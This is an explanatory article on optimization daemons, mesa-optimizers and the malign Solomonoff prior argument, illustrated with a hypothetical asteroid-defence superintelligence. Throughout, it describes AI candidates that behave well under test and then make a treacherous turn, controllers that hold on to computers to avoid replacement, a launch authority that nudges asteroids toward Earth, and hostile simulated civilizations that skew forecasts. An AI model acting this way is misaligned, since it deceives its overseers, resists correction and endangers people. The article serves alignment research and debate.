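# Optimization daemons arising from a superintelligence's own search and planning

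## What an optimization daemon is and how search could produce one

An optimization daemon is an optimizer that arises from another optimizer's search but pursues a different goal from the one guiding that search. The idea comes from AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend. Much of the writing about it covers how developers train AI systems, and less of it covers systems that are already finished. A superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than people at nearly all intellectual work, would solve problems by searching through many plans, programs and hypotheses, and some of what it found might have aims of its own. On this argument, even an aligned superintelligence could find and run something misaligned.

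### Optimizers, searches and candidates

An optimizer is a system that searches among possibilities for ones that score highly on some goal. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, add that the system must explicitly represent the goal. Whether something is an optimizer therefore depends on how it works inside, not on what it achieves. A bottle cap, their example of a non-optimizer, keeps water in a bottle but runs no search, because its designer did the searching. Similarly, training optimizes most image classifiers to make few errors, but the classifiers don't optimize anything themselves.

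The outer search is the search that an AI itself runs to solve a problem. Each plan, program or hypothesis it considers is a candidate, and the outer objective is the score it uses to rank them. Runtime is the period after training, when the finished AI is at work. A daemon at runtime would be a candidate, or part of one, that is itself an optimizer with a goal different from the outer objective.

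A search could select a daemon because it scores candidates on what they do in the cases tested, not on why they do it. Hubinger and colleagues give a toy example from training in which an agent learns to navigate mazes and receives a reward of 1 if it reaches a door and 0 otherwise. In all the training mazes, the doors happen to be red. An agent whose goal is to reach something red therefore earns the same reward as one whose goal is to reach a door, and their scores on those mazes can't distinguish them. In a maze with blue doors and some red objects that are not doors, the door-seeking agent goes to the door and the other goes to the red objects, navigating as skilfully as before. The same problem applies to any search that ranks candidates by their results on a limited set of cases. Unlike a program with an ordinary bug, which fails at its task, an optimizer with the wrong goal keeps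 pursuing that goal competently.

### Natural selection as the standard illustration

Nearly every account of daemons begins with human evolution. Natural selection favoured DNA that built organisms good at reproducing that DNA. Most of these organisms, such as plants, run on fixed responses and do not try to achieve anything. Humans, however, make plans, mostly for goals other than increasing the number of copies of their genes in the next generation. In his essay *Thou Art Godshatter*, Eliezer Yudkowsky points out that people have no instinctive revulsion against condoms, and that sexual pleasure does not depend on whether the act can lead to children.

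Yudkowsky tells the story in more detail in *Optimization daemons*, a page he wrote for the online encyclopedia Arbital. Natural selection kept early human brains because their goals correlated well with reproduction. Then people began to create and share ideas, and their abilities grew so quickly that they were soon living in circumstances unlike the ones in which selection had shaped them. The correlation became unreliable. Yudkowsky calls humans daemons of natural selection. He warns that although humans turned out more humane than natural selection, this gives no reason to expect a daemon that arises inside an AI to be humane.

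Some people who use the evolutionary analogy acknowledge its limits. Hubinger and colleagues call it "an evocative analogy" and to some extent an existence proof, but they do not expect it to survive intense scrutiny. One mismatch is that natural selection contains no explicit representation of reproductive fitness, so it counts as an optimizer only in a loose sense. In *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus* (2021), Abram Demski, a researcher on the theory of AI agents, regards the evolutionary story as merely illustrative and complains that people argue against it when they should be looking for a proof that daemons will not arise.

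*Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* goes further and reads the same history as a success. The "sharp left turn" is a sudden gain in ability that alignment does not keep up with. The essay argues that humans are probably the most successful mammal species ever by evolution's own measure. Humans also retain some drive to have children. This is a fair objection to treating human history as a record of catastrophic misalignment, but an optimization process with one target still produced optimizers with other targets. The human case cannot settle how often that happens or how much harm follows.

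### From a 2003 mailing list to "mesa-optimizer"

On 31 December 2003 Wei Dai, a computer engineer, sent a message to SL4, a mailing list on superintelligence and other far-reaching technology. He asked, "Why are we not faithful servants of our genes?" He argued that genes had kept humans reproducing through built-in desires and through inherited philosophies, chiefly religious ones, that justified having children. Birth control made the desires easy to bypass. Parasitic memes, ideas that spread at the expense of their hosts' fertility, were by then evolving too fast for the philosophies to hold them off, and whole societies had fallen below replacement fertility. Dai expected AI designers to fare no better. A superintelligence would find it trivial to get around built-in constraints, and it might find human arguments for treating humans well as silly as a modern reader finds the biblical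 command to "fill the earth".

The message ended with some hopeful suggestions, including building only one superintelligence. Dai also proposed that if the system consisted of several internal agents, its designers should make the channels between them unsuitable for passing on memes. This proposal already places the problem inside a working superintelligence, although Dai had in mind ideas spreading among its parts, not a search producing a new optimizer.

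Almost nobody took up the message. Dai had largely forgotten it until he saw it referenced in *Mesa-Optimization*, an entry on the wiki of LessWrong, a discussion forum for rationality and AI. When he reposted the message as *My 2003 Post on the Evolutionary Argument for AI Misalignment*, he wrote that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the research group Yudkowsky co-founded, "probably reinvented the idea" around 2016. He remembered hearing people discuss it at a MIRI workshop on decision theory and thinking it was new. He thinks the message has aged well except for the hopeful suggestions in its last paragraph.

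Yudkowsky's Arbital page, which LessWrong Wiki's *Optimization daemons* dates to "probably" 2016, belongs to that second start. The page gave the idea its name, and its main AI example involves no human trainer. In the example, an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with abilities as broad as a person's, heavily optimizes one of its own internal systems. A daemon then arises and takes over the AGI. Its goal is to maximize something that had previously correlated with the amount of available RAM, the computer's working memory. The subject has therefore included the case of an AI whose own search goes wrong since it was named. Jessica Taylor, then at MIRI, discussed this case in two February 2017 posts, starting with *Are daemons a problem for ideal agents?*.

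Hubinger and colleagues introduced the term "mesa-optimizer" in 2019 to replace "optimization daemon", which they thought potentially misleading because it had grown out of discussions of humans and evolution and carried anthropomorphic connotations. The new term plays on "meta". A meta-optimizer works one level above an ordinary optimizer, for instance by tuning a learning algorithm. Evan Hubinger explained on AXRP (2021), a podcast about AI risk research, that "mesa" is the opposite prefix, so a mesa-optimizer sits one level below. The base optimizer is the process that searches for a model, and a mesa-optimizer is a model that itself runs a search.

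The change of term also narrowed the subject. Hubinger and colleagues mostly considered a simple learning algorithm as the base optimizer. They set aside the case of an intelligent agent that chooses to create a subagent, noting only that some of their considerations still apply to it. Some later writers use "mesa-optimizer" for any optimizer that a search finds. The narrower sense, an optimizer that training produces inside a model, is more useful here because "daemon" can then refer to an optimizer that a finished AI's own search may find.

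### Upstream and downstream daemons

In 2018 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano published a short, informal post, *Open question*, about whether the smallest circuit that solves a problem could be a daemon. In an exchange in the comments, Dai asked why evolution had not given humans the goal of maximizing their genetic fitness. His answer was that a brain with that goal would not have had enough computing power to work out a good way to achieve it. Evolution instead gave humans goals that would have been useful steps towards fitness in the ancestral environment, such as eating tasty food and making friends. Humans keep pursuing those goals after they leave that environment.

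Christiano agreed and distinguished two worries. An upstream daemon pursues some Y that leads to the outer objective, X, in the cases tested. It need not know anything about X. Dai's example is tasty food, which helped ancestral humans survive and have children but may lead to illness in someone surrounded by cheap sugar. A downstream daemon pursues some Z that X leads to, so it deliberately produces X as a means to Z.

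Christiano's example of the second kind is a predictor. Suppose someone searches for an algorithm that has made good predictions in the past and uses it to make predictions in the future. The search may return an agent that predicts well only because it has realized that good predictors are the ones that survive selection. Under different conditions, the agent may no longer have that reason and may issue "predictions" that serve its own goals at the user's expense. Alignment researchers call it a treacherous turn when an agent behaves well under test and then behaves harmfully once that serves its goals. A candidate is malign if it would use its influence against the goals of the system that selected it.

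The distinction matters most for testing. Christiano thought upstream daemons much more likely but much easier to deal with, because a developer can try a wide range of situations and look for one in which Y and X diverge. A downstream daemon is an adversary that looks for the first opportunity to defect without being noticed. The decisive situation may be one in which it is powerful enough to seize control, which is very hard to stage safely in advance.

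Christiano said that real cases could mix upstream and downstream daemons, and he was unsure whether anyone could separate the two. Dai pointed out that Yudkowsky's Arbital page describes only upstream daemons, and the RAM example fits that reading. Christiano answered that people at MIRI and elsewhere usually describe daemons as starting upstream and becoming downstream as they grow more capable. He argued that without that second step, it is hard to be so pessimistic about testing in a wider range of cases. Dai was also concerned that the wider tests might fail, leaving a careful project unsure how to proceed while less careful ones overtook it.

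### An asteroid defence that runs for centuries

Suppose people build an aligned superintelligence and give it the job of protecting the Earth from asteroids for several centuries. Its training is over. It has telescopes, a fleet of interceptors and a lot of computing power, and it runs three kinds of outer search.

The AI searches over plans for when to launch interceptors, and its outer objective is to minimize the expected damage from asteroid impacts. Most candidate plans are just schedules, which have no goals of their own. But a plan can also include setting up an automated launch authority that chooses its own targets and aims to complete as many interceptions as it can. In every future the AI simulates, more interceptions mean fewer impacts, so this plan scores well. The launch authority would be an upstream daemon. In a century with few dangerous asteroids, it could increase its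 number of interceptions by nudging harmless asteroids towards the Earth and then intercepting them.

The AI searches over programs to find a controller that steers the interceptors. The outer objective is the share of simulated asteroids that the controller deflects. A controller may itself search among possible trajectories without being a daemon, provided that the goal of that search is to deflect asteroids. A downstream daemon here would be a controller that plans to keep its hold on the defence network's computers, and that aims well because the AI replaces controllers that miss. It would lose that reason to aim well once it commanded enough interceptors to prevent its replacement.

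It also searches over hypotheses about how governments will react, for example to an interceptor that passes over their territory. The outer objective is accurate forecasting. A good hypothesis about a government may have to model officials who scheme and plan, so it is normal for a hypothesis to contain optimizers, and they are harmless as long as their plans concern only the modelled world. A modelled planner becomes dangerous if it works out that a real decision-maker is relying on its behaviour as a forecast. It could behave accurately for decades to keep its hypothesis at the top of the ranking, then distort one forecast to get the launch decision it wants.

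### Four views

Writers disagree about how seriously to take such cases. Yudkowsky and Demski expect powerful search to find optimizers with goals of their own unless something rules them out, and Yudkowsky lists four conditions that would. *Embedded Agency* (2019), by Demski and Scott Garrabrant, treats any real agent as made of parts that can work against each other. Christiano sees a special danger in searching over hypotheses, above all in Solomonoff induction, an idealized method of prediction that considers every possible program and favours the short ones. Others hold that a search need not produce inner agents, or need not run the ones it finds. Taylor gives the example of an agent that could get a design for a Neptune rocket by asking a simulated civilization. She thinks a capable enough agent would probably contain its daemons, though it would lose some efficiency.

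## The case that powerful search will find optimizers with goals of their own

Demski gives the shortest version of this argument in *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus*. He had machine learning in mind, but the steps themselves don't mention training, so they can also describe an outer search at runtime:

1. A rich space of candidates contains some malign optimizers, even if they make up a tiny fraction of it.
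2. A powerful search throws away nearly the whole space and keeps only the candidates with very high scores.
3. Some of the malign optimizers have very high scores.
4. The search therefore has some chance of selecting a malign optimizer.

The first step is hard to deny when the candidates are programs in a general-purpose language. If the asteroid defence AI searches all controllers up to a certain length, its search space includes every scheming controller within that length. The step fails for a narrower space, such as a list of possible launch dates.

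Garrabrant explains why the second step matters in *Optimization Amplifies* (2018). Only about one draw in 32,000 from a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 exceeds 4, so someone making a single draw can ignore the possibility. The largest of a million draws, however, will almost certainly exceed 4. Garrabrant thinks people could avert an asteroid or a plague with a scientist's ordinary level of confidence, but that AI alignment needs something closer to a mathematician's precision, because strong optimization selects extreme cases. In the asteroid defence, the need for this precision comes from the AI's search for controllers rather than from the asteroids.

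However, a search for good controllers will favour malign ones only if they tend to score better than the rest, just as keeping the largest of a million random numbers does not favour those drawn on a particular day. Most of the dispute is therefore about the third step.

The alignment researcher John Wentworth challenged that step in the comments on Demski's post. He treats the outer objective, the data and the searcher's prior beliefs as a single specification of what the searcher wants. If that specification is right, he argues, the candidate with the best possible score is the best one, so a malign agent can win only by manipulating an imperfect search. Demski replied that a search usually lacks the information needed to score candidates properly. The asteroid AI needs a controller that will deflect real asteroids over several centuries, but it has to choose one using simulated asteroids.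 Better simulations would narrow the gap, but Demski and Garrabrant point out in *Embedded Agency* that closing it would require an exact model of the whole relevant future and the ability to run it repeatedly.

The argument's conclusion is only that the search might select something malign. Demski had written that the heart of the problem was the lack of any argument ruling this out. Richard Ngo, another alignment researcher, objected that this was "privileging the hypothesis", or singling out one possibility for attention without enough evidence for it. Demski conceded that he had over-sold his point and that there must be some positive reason for concern. His reason was that these optimizers are in the search space and would score well, "so why wouldn't we expect to see them?"

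### Subgoals, pointers and search

*Embedded Agency* gives three reasons why an agent might end up with parts that work against each other, although nobody would want to build it that way.

The first is subgoals. Dividing a task into smaller ones may be the only efficient way to do it, but an agent that builds houses should not create a sub-agent that cares only about stairs. A sub-agent whose only goal is to make money might suggest plans that look merely profitable but would destroy the world to make more money. A good subgoal would refer to the main goal, so that the sub-agent cared about stairs only as parts of houses.

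Rohin Shah, also an alignment researcher, thought this reasoning assumed too much. Commenting on *Subsystem Alignment* (2018), an earlier post by Demski and Garrabrant, he observed that an agent can pursue a subgoal for a limited time, with a restricted set of actions or using only normal strategies. When he writes a post, for example, he tries to write a good one but doesn't recheck every word to make it as informative as possible. His point suggests a safer design for the automated launch authority, whose mandate could expire every day, but it is less helpful for a sub-agent that nobody designed.

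The second reason is that a subsystem needs a pointer, a simpler instruction that stands in for the agent's whole goal. If a stair-building subsystem had the whole goal of building a good house, it would be a second house-builder inside the agent and would save no work. Demski and Garrabrant ask how an agent can tell a subsystem to do X without encouraging it to convince the rest of the agent that it is doing X.

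They illustrate the difficulty with an agent in which one part tries to hold accurate beliefs and another uses those beliefs to judge its success. If the second part becomes much more capable than the first, the second may decide to fool the first. A reader asked how the belief-forming part could be too strong. Garrabrant described one that distorts its beliefs slightly to trick the rest of the agent into giving it more control, then uses that control to make the world more predictable. He called this "pretty unrealistic" and thought a real system would be much more likely to go off in a random direction.

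The third reason, search, is the one that leads to daemons. Demski and Garrabrant think the first two problems may be manageable for subsystems that humans design or that an AI deliberately sets up. But an agent will eventually have divided a problem as far as it knows how, and will then have to rely on trial and error. Machine learning researchers already find it easier to write a program that searches for a good translation system than to write the system themselves. If the problem is hard enough and the search powerful enough, the solution may itself be an optimizer. Misalignment can then arise in two ways, because the outer objective may differ from what people want and the found optimizer's goal may differ from the outer objective.

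### Why the found goal would differ

An optimizer found by the search must score well in the cases the search checks and make the problem easier, because finding one that just repeats the outer search would be pointless. Demski and Garrabrant infer that its goal will tend to resemble a good heuristic, or rule of thumb, which is easier to pursue than the outer objective and generally different from it. For example, a search for ways to make pizza may find an optimizer whose goals are to knead dough and chop ingredients.

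In the asteroid defence, a controller in flight may have too little time to calculate where an asteroid will be a century after the impact. It could instead search for the trajectory that produces the hardest collision, which would make it an upstream daemon. If all the simulated asteroids are solid rock, harder collisions cause larger deflections and the controller scores very well. A real asteroid may be a loose pile of rubble, and the hardest collision could break it into several pieces still heading for the Earth.

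Not every difference in goals is dangerous. A controller with a slight preference for hard collisions may never encounter an asteroid where that preference matters. Demski and Garrabrant worry that a more capable optimizer can notice small differences between the test cases and the real world and exploit them to pursue its own goals.

A system could try to avoid creating optimizers with their own goals by searching for designs instead of designers. The house-builder, for example, would consider many possible staircases without creating anything that cares about stairs. Demski and Garrabrant argue that powerful optimizers will still have an incentive to become agents, because acting on the world is useful for almost any goal.

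The online story *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth* describes how a search for answers might produce an agent even if the system answering has no goals. Its fictional language model has no plans and no memory between questions. When a user asks for a better way to get a lot of paperclips by tomorrow, the model replies with a short program that prompts the model for a list of ideas, prompts it again for code to carry out each one, and runs all the code. The user ignores it. In an alternative ending, the user runs the program, and the many copies of the model begin to coordinate and improve the system they belong to, until that system kills the user. The program's goal is what the user asked for, without the limits the user took for granted. Because the story is fiction, it can't show how often this would happen, but it clearly illustrates how an optimizer can be a high-scoring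 answer to an ordinary request.

In *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin*, Rob Bensinger makes a related argument that the danger lies in sequences of actions that push the world into a state that is very hard to reach. He thinks that if people picked a plan at random from all those that would achieve a superhumanly ambitious technological goal, carrying it out would very probably kill everyone. This argument doesn't depend on an inner agent. However, an aligned superintelligence would not choose at random, and would reject any plan it could see was lethal. A daemon is a further problem for such an AI because the daemon's goal may not show in the plan's predicted results.

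### The treacherous turn inside a search

Demski and Garrabrant warn that a capable candidate could become a downstream daemon by noticing the search that is evaluating it. It would then look for signs that the testing was over, so it could make a treacherous turn. Demski's 2021 post uses "treacherous turn" more loosely, for any case in which an optimizer performs well under test and then competently pursues unwanted goals. In that sense, the rubble-pile controller makes a treacherous turn without deceiving anyone. A deliberate treacherous turn demands much more of a controller, which would need to know or work out that something is testing it, what the tester wants to see and when the tests will end.

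The AI could try to catch such a controller by leading it to believe that the tests are over and it now commands real interceptors, when it is still in a simulation. The AI could do this many times. Demski and Garrabrant compare this to a nested dream. They doubt that it would work well, because good performance in machine learning ordinarily means good performance on average, and a treacherous turn is an "error" that an adversary can place where it does the most damage.

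Suppose two controllers each miss one asteroid in a million. The first misses at random, so its one miss will probably be a small rock that would have burned up anyway. The second misses only when the asteroid is large enough to destroy a civilization. Their average records are the same. Giving extra weight to large asteroids would help in this case, but the AI would have to know in advance which moments matter most. Demski and Garrabrant see a further problem with telling the candidates which moments those are. The tester hopes that good behaviour in the less important cases will carry over to the important ones, but a scheming candidate that knows the difference can behave well only in the less important cases.

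They also describe a simpler problem to show the limits of testing. A tester wants a program that only ever prints 1, and a single 0 would be a catastrophe. The tester cannot understand the code, only watch what it prints. Some programs of a given length print 1 forever, while others print 1 for a long time before printing 0. To be certain that a program is safe, the tester must watch it for longer than the longest such delay. As the permitted length increases, that delay grows faster than any function a computer can calculate, so no practical amount of testing gives certainty about every program. A superintelligence would be less helpless than this tester, since it could read much of the code and reject programs it did not understand, but the example is still a reason not to rely on good behaviour alone.

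### How the chances work out

A short calculation shows how a tiny number of malign candidates can matter, and also how they can fail to. Let e be the share of candidates that are malign. Let p be the chance that a malign candidate passes the bar the search sets, and let q be the chance that a benign one does. Here "benign" covers every candidate that is not malign, including all the useless ones. If the search picks at random from the candidates that pass, the chance that it picks a malign one is:

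ep / (ep + (1 − e)q)

Suppose, purely for illustration, that the AI's search covers 10^15 controllers and one in a billion is malign (e = 10^-9). That makes a million malign controllers. If one in a hundred of them passes (p = 10^-2), 10,000 malign controllers remain.

Suppose the task is so hard that a benign controller has a one in a trillion chance of passing (q = 10^-12). Then about 1,000 benign controllers pass, and about 91% of the controllers that pass are malign. If the task is easier and a benign controller has a one in a million chance (q = 10^-6), about a billion benign controllers pass, and only about one in 100,000 of those that pass is malign.

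The two cases differ only in q. Both have the same number of malign controllers, which are equally likely to pass. The odds that the search picks a malign candidate are e / (1 − e) multiplied by p/q, so for a given e they depend only on p/q. If one candidate in a billion is malign, the odds are even when p/q is about a billion. In the first case p/q is ten billion, and in the second it is ten thousand.

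There is reason to expect a high ratio on a hard task, because most programs do nothing useful, while a capable schemer works out what the test rewards and does it. But a controller that sincerely aims to deflect asteroids can plan just as well, and every such controller that passes raises q. High scores for optimizers are therefore not enough to make p/q large. The case also requires showing that malign optimizers outnumber the benign candidates that pass, or come close enough to make the risk unacceptable.

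Nobody knows how to bound the ratio. Demski says people often suggest that a malign optimizer must be more complex than a benign candidate, because it has to represent a goal and plan as well as do the task. If someone could prove this, a search could favour less complex candidates, but he knows of no way to prove it. Limits on a program's length or speed might help, but that is a large, separate question.

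Michael Cohen, who had proposed a formal solution to the problem, was more hopeful. He told Demski that some approaches "might" separate the two kinds of candidate, though he was not certain. His own method compares the predictions of several leading hypotheses, and it depends on the malign ones not having substantially more weight than the benign ones. He also cautioned that a problem with a 10% chance of existing can be well worth working on, but that people can go wrong if they build its existence too deeply into their view of the world. That caution is reasonable here because the formula gives near certainty or near safety depending on a number that no one has measured.

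### Yudkowsky's four conditions

Without a bound, Yudkowsky asks on his Arbital page that at least one of four conditions hold wherever a system applies any kind of optimization. The asteroid AI therefore needs to meet at least one condition in each of its three searches, but the condition can differ between searches.

Daemons would not arise if the optimization were too weak to create them, but people would also need to know this reliably. When Yudkowsky wrote the page, around 2016, existing systems seemed too weak to him, though he doubted whether anyone could know it reliably. The asteroid AI could meet this condition in minor tasks, such as choosing between three times to service a telescope. The condition would be hard to meet in the main searches, which use a lot of computing power on difficult problems for centuries. Nobody has identified a level of search below which daemons cannot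 arise, so the AI would have to leave a wide safety margin and accept worse plans and controllers.

However hard the AI searches, it can't find a daemon if the search space doesn't contain one. Yudkowsky thinks, for example, that a three-layer neural network with no feedback loops and fewer than a trillion neurons would probably never produce a daemon. The AI could meet this condition for its controllers by fixing a steering formula and searching only for the best values of a dozen numbers in it. The resulting controller would probably handle unusual asteroids less well than a program of unlimited form. The condition is much harder to meet for hypotheses about governments, because a useful hypothesis may have to represent people who plan.

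A related safeguard limits what a candidate can do instead of what it can contain. In the comments on *Subsystem Alignment*, nostalgebraist described a machine learning model from his work that can only choose which of a set of items to show users. He thought that not much could go wrong if a superhuman AGI replaced the model but kept the same output channel. However, the width of the channel matters less than what it controls. A controller that can only issue thruster commands also has a narrow channel, but those commands move an interceptor that can push an asteroid towards the Earth.

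**The AI understands daemons well enough to avoid creating them.** A superintelligence is the kind of system most likely to meet this condition. The asteroid AI could recognize that an automated launch authority would have its own goal, and so approve every launch itself. Yudkowsky warns against replacing this general understanding with a rule against one type of daemon, because the search may return the nearest thing the rule allows. For example, if the AI's designers prohibited controllers that model the AI, its search might find one that models only the schedule on which controllers are replaced, and that controller could still work out when to behave well. To meet the condition, the AI would have to recognize dangerous reasoning even in forms that nobody had listed.

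**Any subagents the AI creates share all of its goals and safety properties.** Yudkowsky gives the example of an AI that has a limited task, avoids large effects on the world, does not optimize too hard and lets people shut it down. Its subagents must have the same task and restraint, and the same button must shut them down. The AI and its subagents together must also not optimize too hard, so the asteroid AI could not get around its limits by setting up a thousand moderate launch authorities. A launch authority that met this condition would aim to minimize the damage from asteroids and have no reason to nudge harmless ones towards the Earth.

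This last condition conflicts with the reason for creating subagents, which is to save effort by having them work on something smaller than the whole problem. A launch authority that shared all of the AI's goals would have to weigh everything the AI weighs. The AI might accept that extra work for a few subagents that it designs itself. For a controller that it finds by search, it would also have to establish what the controller's goals are, and a downstream daemon would give the same answers under test as a controller that shared the AI's goals.

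## The case that hypotheses about the world can contain hostile agents

The asteroid defence AI can't keep planners out of its hypotheses about governments, because governments consist of people who plan. Christiano has argued that even a hypothesis about something that makes no plans, such as the next reading from a telescope, could contain agents who predict well in order to gain influence over whoever relies on the prediction. His argument concerns Solomonoff induction, which no real computer could carry out, and much of the later dispute is about how far the argument applies to machines that could exist.

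### Predicting with every possible program

Arbital's *Solomonoff induction* credits the mathematician Ray Solomonoff with inventing the method in the 1960s. The method predicts the next bit, a 0 or a 1, in a sequence such as a sensor's output. Every program that prints a sequence of bits counts as a hypothesis. Before any data arrive, a program L bits long gets a weight of about 2^-L, so each extra bit halves the weight. These starting weights make up the Solomonoff prior, also known as the universal prior. The method then discards every program whose output disagrees with the data and predicts the next bit from a weighted average of the remaining programs' predictions.

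Suppose only three programs still fit the data, with lengths of 10, 12 and 13 bits. Their weights are 1/1,024, 1/4,096 and 1/8,192. If the 12-bit program prints a 1 next and the other two print a 0, the method gives 0 a probability of 9/11, or about 82%.

*A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (Neth, 2022) describes two well-known problems with the method. No computer can calculate the prior exactly, and the weights depend on the choice of universal Turing machine, in effect the programming language, but priors based on different languages converge as data accumulate.

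The method also has a guarantee, which *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) restates. If some program generates the sequence, the total number of wrong predictions is at most a multiple of the length of the shortest such program, so the errors eventually stop even on an endless sequence. But the guarantee doesn't limit when the errors happen, and a forecaster could make one on the day the asteroid AI has to decide whether to launch.

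### How a short program could contain a hostile civilization

Christiano set out his argument in a 2016 blog post, *What does the universal prior actually look like?*, and Mark Xu (2020) explained it at greater length in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*. Xu imagines using the prior to predict what a person will type next. One program might simulate the person and the room. Another might simulate the whole universe from its beginning and pick out the person's keystrokes. The second program would take vastly longer to run, but it might be shorter, because the universe may have started in a simpler state than the room is in now. Solomonoff induction ignores running time, so it would favour the shorter program. A third program might simulate a different universe, whose inhabitants simulate ours and output what the person types.

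Suppose a program with simple laws of physics runs long enough to produce life and then an advanced civilization. The civilization discovers how simple its physics is and realizes that someone elsewhere may be running its universe as a hypothesis. It works out which parts of its universe a short program would be likely to read as output. It then arranges matter there to spell out the data that an important sensor elsewhere will record, so that the program predicts well and keeps its weight. The civilization is a downstream daemon, and it makes its treacherous turn by sending a false prediction when a decision it cares about depends on the next one.

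Xu uses this story to answer the objection that a malign program must be longer than an honest one because it needs instructions for when to turn malign. The program needs no such instructions because it describes only some physics and a way of reading the output, and the inhabitants come up with the strategy themselves.

Such a roundabout program would outweigh an honest description of our universe because the honest program also has to pick out one particular sensor from everything in the universe, which may take many bits. The civilization can do much of this narrowing down by reasoning. It needs to consider only worlds where someone uses the Solomonoff prior to make an important decision, and only versions of the prior in which its own universe has a short description. People who write about the argument call this the "anthropic update". Xu guesses that between one in a million and one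 in a billion universes use a suitable version, and that perhaps one decision in 1,000 is important. On these guesses, ignoring all the rest would save between 30 and 40 bits.

Xu also estimates how long the hostile program would be, using Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die according to simple rules. He allows about 4 bytes for the rules, 8 for a starting pattern that leads to intelligent life and 2 for reading the output. He rounds the total up to about 16 bytes and gives 10 to 1,000 bytes as a reasonable range. By comparison, he thinks it would take at least a million bytes to specify a world in which someone uses this prior to make this decision. The figure for the starting pattern is a guess, and Xu says he is no expert.

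If the honest program has h bits and the hostile one has m, and both fit the data, the odds in favour of the hostile one are 2^(h − m). A 20-bit difference in length favours the shorter program by about a million to one. The argument therefore depends on a small difference between h and m, two large numbers that nobody knows how to calculate.

In *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, Cole Wyeth (2025) explains that he had been sceptical because he thought that if the prior gave serious weight to being in a simulation, this was correct and we should do the same. He partly changed his mind because Solomonoff induction ignores the fact that a predictor is a machine inside the world it predicts. Under the prior, the data might come from the inside of a star or from a cloud of dust. An honest program therefore needs extra bits to place the sensor on a planet with a decision-maker,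 while a civilization that cares only about decision-makers does not need most of those bits. Wyeth could not tell whether this saving is larger than the number of bits needed to describe the hostile universe. He concluded that the argument has no obvious logical flaw, but guessed that the prior is probably not malign "in practice".

### What critics say about the hostile civilization

LessWrong's *Malign Prior Arguments* lists ten posts on the subject from 2018 to 2025, including Charlie Steiner's 2022 post *The Solomonoff prior is malign. It's not a big deal.* Several objections concern how much the hostile civilization would have to know and do.

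Cohen argued that a civilization inside a program could not know how anyone reads its universe, because the program's output has no effect on the world inside and the civilization would never see it. In the comments on Cohen's *Response to "What does the universal prior actually look like?"*, Christiano replied with a story from such a civilization's point of view. The civilization learns that a tiny program describes its physics, and spends a billion billion years studying how others might read the output. It then writes its message in star-sized clumps of matter and in the results of extreme high-energy experiments, and never finds out whether anyone received it. Even if a civilization makes such an attempt with a probability of only 1%, this lowers its weight by a factor of only 100, or about 7 bits.

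Cohen was not persuaded, arguing that intelligence and effort don't help someone who knows nothing about the output, and that there is little point in acting on a blind guess. Christiano thought Cohen was making the wrong comparison. Very few ways of reading a universe pick out a signal that its inhabitants control, but very few pick out an ordinary camera on Earth either. The inhabitants can also use many signals at once. Christiano has the better argument on this narrower point, since the hostile program only has to do better than the honest one, but his view that deliberate signals would win by a huge margin is still an intuition.

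Many civilizations with different values might try to influence the same decision, and their efforts could cancel out. Xu answers that the simplest civilization might have most of the weight. If 100 of them had equal weight, each could act with a probability of 1%, so they would rarely interfere with each other. The attack could also take more resources than it is worth, because it requires detailed simulations of other universes. Xu accepts that whether it does is an open question, but expects the attack to be easier for civilizations with a lot of computing power.

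Wyeth adds that the hostile universe must produce intelligent life fairly early, because specifying a very late moment in its history may take many bits, and that its inhabitants must care a great deal about universes they can never visit. He also argues that the hostile hypothesis should lose weight as important moments pass and nobody intervenes. Replying to an earlier version of Wyeth's case, Dai said that simulators could stop a simulation some time after intervening in it and start a new one from a copy in which they had not yet intervened, so the total weight of the simulations would not fall. Wyeth thinks a predictor would still eventually learn that nobody was going to intervene, but that the possibility of an intervention might influence it for many years.

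A reader of Wyeth's post suggested that a better theory of decision-making would solve the problem. Hostile simulators have a reason to simulate an agent only if it would give in to them, so the agent could adopt a policy of never giving in. Another reader objected that an agent needs beliefs about its situation before it can apply any policy. A malign hypothesis would be part of those beliefs, so the agent would not see it as a threat.

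In *Am I confused about the "malign universal prior" argument?* (2024), nostalgebraist wrote that the argument had never made sense to him. The discussion centered on the fact that nobody can compute the Solomonoff prior. Real users would have to approximate it, and the civilizations inside their hypotheses would have to reason with an even rougher approximation. It isn't clear that conclusions about the exact prior would hold for these approximations. One commenter thought the hypothetical was confused, because the answer depends on how someone gets access to an uncomputable prior.

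### What a bounded forecaster would still face

In *Open question*, Christiano wrote that he was "pretty convinced" that daemons are a real problem for Solomonoff induction, and that intuitively the cause is "too much compute". A method that ignores running time can consider a hypothesis that runs a universe for billions of years to produce a single bit. The asteroid AI has limited computing power and could never run such a hypothesis, which rules out the literal version of the story. This doesn't settle whether a penalty on slow programs would keep out every daemon.

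A superintelligence's predictions can be skewed by its own reasoning about who might be simulating it. David Matolcsi illustrates this in *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument* (2024) with a story about an Oracle, a superintelligence that honestly predicts what people will observe. Humans are deciding whether to fight their alien neighbours or give in to their demands, and they ask the Oracle how likely their president is to approve of each choice ten years later. By any normal calculation, war is the better choice. But the Oracle reasons that simulations of such a moment take few resources to run, so there may be millions of them for every real one, and it is probably in a simulation itself. It expects the simulators to share the aliens' values, which are more common than human ones, and to show it an approving president only if the humans give in. It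 therefore predicts that giving in is more likely to win approval.

In this version, the Oracle's belief about simulators affects its decision just as a daemon would, even though no hostile program runs on its hardware. This stretches the idea of a daemon, since the search has not produced a new optimizer. A reviewer commenting on *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* also argues that the attack does not depend on Solomonoff induction. According to the reviewer, an AI is vulnerable if it prefers simple explanations, forms hypotheses directly about its own observations, and can reason about which civilizations might be simulating it. A superintelligence would very probably have the first and last of these traits, so the reviewer looks for a defence in changing the second.

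Matolcsi attributes most of the problem to asking for probabilities. A decision in the real world may affect a large part of the universe, while the same decision in a simulation that takes little compute affects very little. He would therefore ask for expected values, which also weight each possibility by how much depends on it. An asteroid AI that used expected values could base its launch decisions on the assumption that the Earth is real, even if it thought it was probably in a simulation. But the outer objective of its search over hypotheses is accurate forecasting, which rewards unweighted probabilities. The AI would have to build the weighting into the search or correct for it afterwards. Matolcsi expects the problem to have little practical importance, at least for some time.

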